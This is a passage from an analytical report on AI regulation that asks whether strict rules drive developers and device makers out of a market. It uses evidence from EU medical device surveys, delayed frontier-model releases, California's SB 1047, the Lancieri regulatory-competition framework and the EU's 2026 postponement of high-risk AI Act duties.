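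Medical technology is closer to the regulated uses of AI. The EU began to apply stricter rules to medical devices in 2021 and to diagnostic tests in 2022. In April 2024 the industry's trade association surveyed 138 makers of devices and 73 makers of tests, and asked where they preferred to seek their first approval before and after the change. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) gives these shares for the EU:

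| Type of manufacturer | Before the new rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medical devices | 72% | 39% |
| Small and medium, medical devices | 77% | 58% |
| Large, diagnostic tests | 85% | 45% |
| Small and medium, diagnostic tests | 92% | 80% |

The share of large device makers that preferred the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Small companies moved less, perhaps because they found it harder to sell overseas.

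These are big changes, but the survey probably overstates what the rules caused. Companies answered both questions at once, so they had to remember their earlier preferences, and the association wanted the EU to simplify the rules. The FDA was also trying to attract manufacturers and, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, had set a goal of making the United States the priority market for new devices. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, two-thirds of respondents said the FDA had adapted well to digital technology, but only 34% said the same of the EU.

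Few of these companies seem to have left Europe. Among the large device makers, 39% raised their research budgets and 18% cut them. In a German industry survey, VDGH's *MDR und IVDR bremsen Innovationen*, research and development still took place mostly in the EU, but over 40% of companies said that they no longer launched innovative products there, so European patients had to wait for some products.

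If an X-ray company can win FDA clearance for its network by matching an older product, it might respond to a European demand for readable models by launching in the United States first and deciding about Europe later. Its American sales would reduce the pressure to redesign the network.

### What AI developers have withheld from Europe

The best available data on frontier models show the same pattern. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

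GovAI's researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than those limited to text. These attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame a regulator.

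GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, though companies and journalists often cite the Act as a reason for late launches, as Euronews (2026) does in its account of GovAI's research. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so a future edition might give a different answer.

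Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They limited a few powerful models to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

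Individual cases have mostly ended in adjustments rather than departures:

- **ChatGPT in Italy.** OpenAI blocked Italian users at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority restricted the service. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.
- **OpenAI's warning.** In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.
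- **Apple and Meta.** In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU, and Meta held back its models that handle images. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
- **Meta and the code.** In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is voluntary, so Meta avoided one way of showing compliance but not the duties themselves.

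None of these companies is known to have changed a model's architecture in response. OpenAI's concessions in Italy were a privacy notice, a form and an age check, all at depth 3 or 4.

The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome overturned the fine in 2026. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication, the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction because the Irish regulator had taken the lead on OpenAI in February 2024. The court did not decide whether the complaint about personal data was right. OpenAI had many possible reasons to choose Dublin as its European base, but a company can change which regulator supervises it without leaving the EU.

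Some developers also stay in a regulated market but comply badly. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a preliminary count by a research laboratory in Dublin, found 39 summaries a few days after enforcement began and estimated that about 20 more were missing. Ignoring a cheap paperwork duty costs less than leaving the market, at least until the Commission imposes a fine.

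Under the earlier decision model, carrying out Altman's warning would have been expensive. Europe accounted for an estimated fifth of worldwide AI spending in 2021, so a developer with a general profit of 100 might earn 20 there. If a rule let it sell only a readable model in Europe, and that model earned 10% less, it would lose 2 plus the cost of maintaining a separate version. Leaving would be more profitable only if that version cost more than 18 a year.

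The result is different if the rule covers only hospitals and banks. Europe's fifth of the regulated niche of 15 is 3, so a second product line costing 5 a year would not pay for itself if only Europe required it. The developer would probably stop selling to those customers and leave them to specialist firms. Leaving the market therefore costs the developer less under a narrow rule than under a broad one, because it gives up only the niche and keeps its European chatbot.

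### California after its frontier law

California was an easier test of whether developers would move, since a company can leave a state and keep its customers there. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving headquarters would not avoid it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

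A year later Newsom signed the state's current frontier AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco, and no frontier developer appears to have left the state because of the law.

This is only weak evidence against Kwon's prediction, which concerned a stricter bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. The law that passed, which Anthropic supported, mostly requires plans, reports and notices, some of which the largest companies already published. It has also been in force for less than a year, and companies don't usually move their headquarters that quickly.

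A company that wanted to escape the rules would also have to find a place with weaker ones, and the more alike the rules are, the less it would gain by moving. New York has passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, describes a broad consensus on how to regulate frontier AI, with disagreements over definitions and scope.

### When the rule moves instead of the company

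Kwon's warning didn't need to be accurate to have an effect. Lancieri and colleagues count the 2024 veto as a case in which technology companies successfully used the international AI race to pressure a governor, and they offer a framework that explains how this can happen.

In the simplest case, a government regulates activity on its own territory, and companies comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity abroad while still supplying customers there. If they move, the government can tolerate it or extend its law beyond its borders. In 2018, for example, after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues think companies seldom move partly because they expect governments to extend their laws in this way.

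When countries compete for companies, a company can offer one of them jobs and exports in return for weak rules, while people elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had more reason to please them.

Banking offers an older example of a company moving and states loosening their rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate allowed by its home state. New York, where Citibank was based, capped rates, while South Dakota abolished its cap in 1980. Citibank soon moved its credit-card business to South Dakota, and Delaware loosened its own law in 1981 to attract other banks. Moving was worthwhile because the applicable rule depended on the bank's location rather than the customer's.

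Lancieri and colleagues describe four places where this competition can settle:

1. Countries keep different rules and companies adapt, as with consumer protection.
2. Governments agree on similar rules, as many have for competition policy.
3. Companies adopt one strict standard everywhere, which is the Brussels effect. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple put the connector on iPhones worldwide.
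4. Countries insist on conflicting rules, and companies withdraw from some of them. Google and Meta left China for this reason.

For AI, they expect the fourth outcome, with occasional cooperation, because governments see the technology as a source of national power. The framework is better for sorting outcomes than for predicting them, because it doesn't include a measure of how much a government cares or how much scale a company would lose. The consensus that CSIS describes looks more like the second outcome, at least for rules about safety plans and incident reports. The fourth outcome seems more likely for a requirement to use a particular architecture, which would be much more controversial.

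### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk duties?

The EU's 2026 decision to delay parts of the AI Act is a good case for testing whether governments relax rules because they fear losing companies. The decision moved the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

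One explanation for the Commission's proposed delay is fear of losing investment. In a 2024 report for the Commission's president, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, criticised the AI Act and EU data protection law as complicated obstacles to competing in AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that month, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. Investors could put their money elsewhere. Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) reports that European AI start-ups raise about $8.5 million in their first funding rounds, against $13 million in the United States. However, the article attributes this gap partly to more cautious investors, and postponing a rule on hiring software would do little to change their caution.

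The other explanation for the delay is that nobody was ready. The official reason, according to The News International's *EU updates AI act, rules delay until 2027* (2026), was to give developers more time to comply. In February 2026 the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk, and Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) describes an industry preparing for duties without knowing whom they covered. The technical standards for companies were also late. The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties once standards and guidance were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. That design would be strange if the policy were meant only to please investors.

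The EU's choice of which duties to postpone is more revealing than what officials said. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. If the EU had mainly feared losing frontier developers, it would have relaxed those rules first, because these companies had threatened to leave and have the most freedom to withhold a product. Jordamøn (2026) also notes in the newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* that the EU preserved its scrutiny of the most powerful systems when it postponed the other deadlines.

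The delay mostly helps banks, employers, device makers and their software suppliers, many of them European. Lack of readiness was probably enough to justify some delay, and worries about European competitiveness made politicians more willing to grant a long one. Fear that frontier developers would leave seems to have mattered least. If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards are finished, lack of readiness will be a much weaker explanation.

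Whatever the reason, the delay hurts anyone who planned to sell inspectable models to European lenders. A firm with a readable credit-scoring model expected its customers to need detailed documentation by August 2026, and must now wait another 16 months for that demand. Regulated companies can get weaker rules by lobbying, without a credible threat to move. In the United States, bank regulators loosened their guidance on models after complaints from banks that could hardly have left the country.

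### Where a developer could escape

Aviation leaves developers the least room to avoid strict rules by moving. Under a 1944 international convention, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet a common minimum. But a manufacturer that wants to sell a foreign design in Europe also needs EASA's approval, and EASA doesn't have to accept another authority's judgement. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA did its own review and allowed the aircraft to fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. A company that moved its cockpit software team to a country with weak rules would still need approval from the authorities that regulate the airlines it wanted to sell to. American and European plans for machine learning differ, so the company might choose which authority to approach first.

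Medical companies can also choose which market to enter first, and the device survey suggests that they do. Choosing America first has a drawback, because over 100 jurisdictions fully or partly accept the EU's approval mark, according to MedTech Europe. In lending, the outcome depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Lenders must tell Americans why they were refused credit, wherever the lender keeps its computers, but the interest rate a bank may charge on a credit card depends on the bank's home state.

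Rules for general software, such as a requirement that every chatbot be readable, would be the easiest to escape. A developer can offer a chatbot from abroad, avoid medical claims, leave out a feature in one region or publish the weights. But these are also the only rules that would directly change the product most people use. Sector rules are harder to escape because they bind the airline, hospital or lender, wherever the developer is based.
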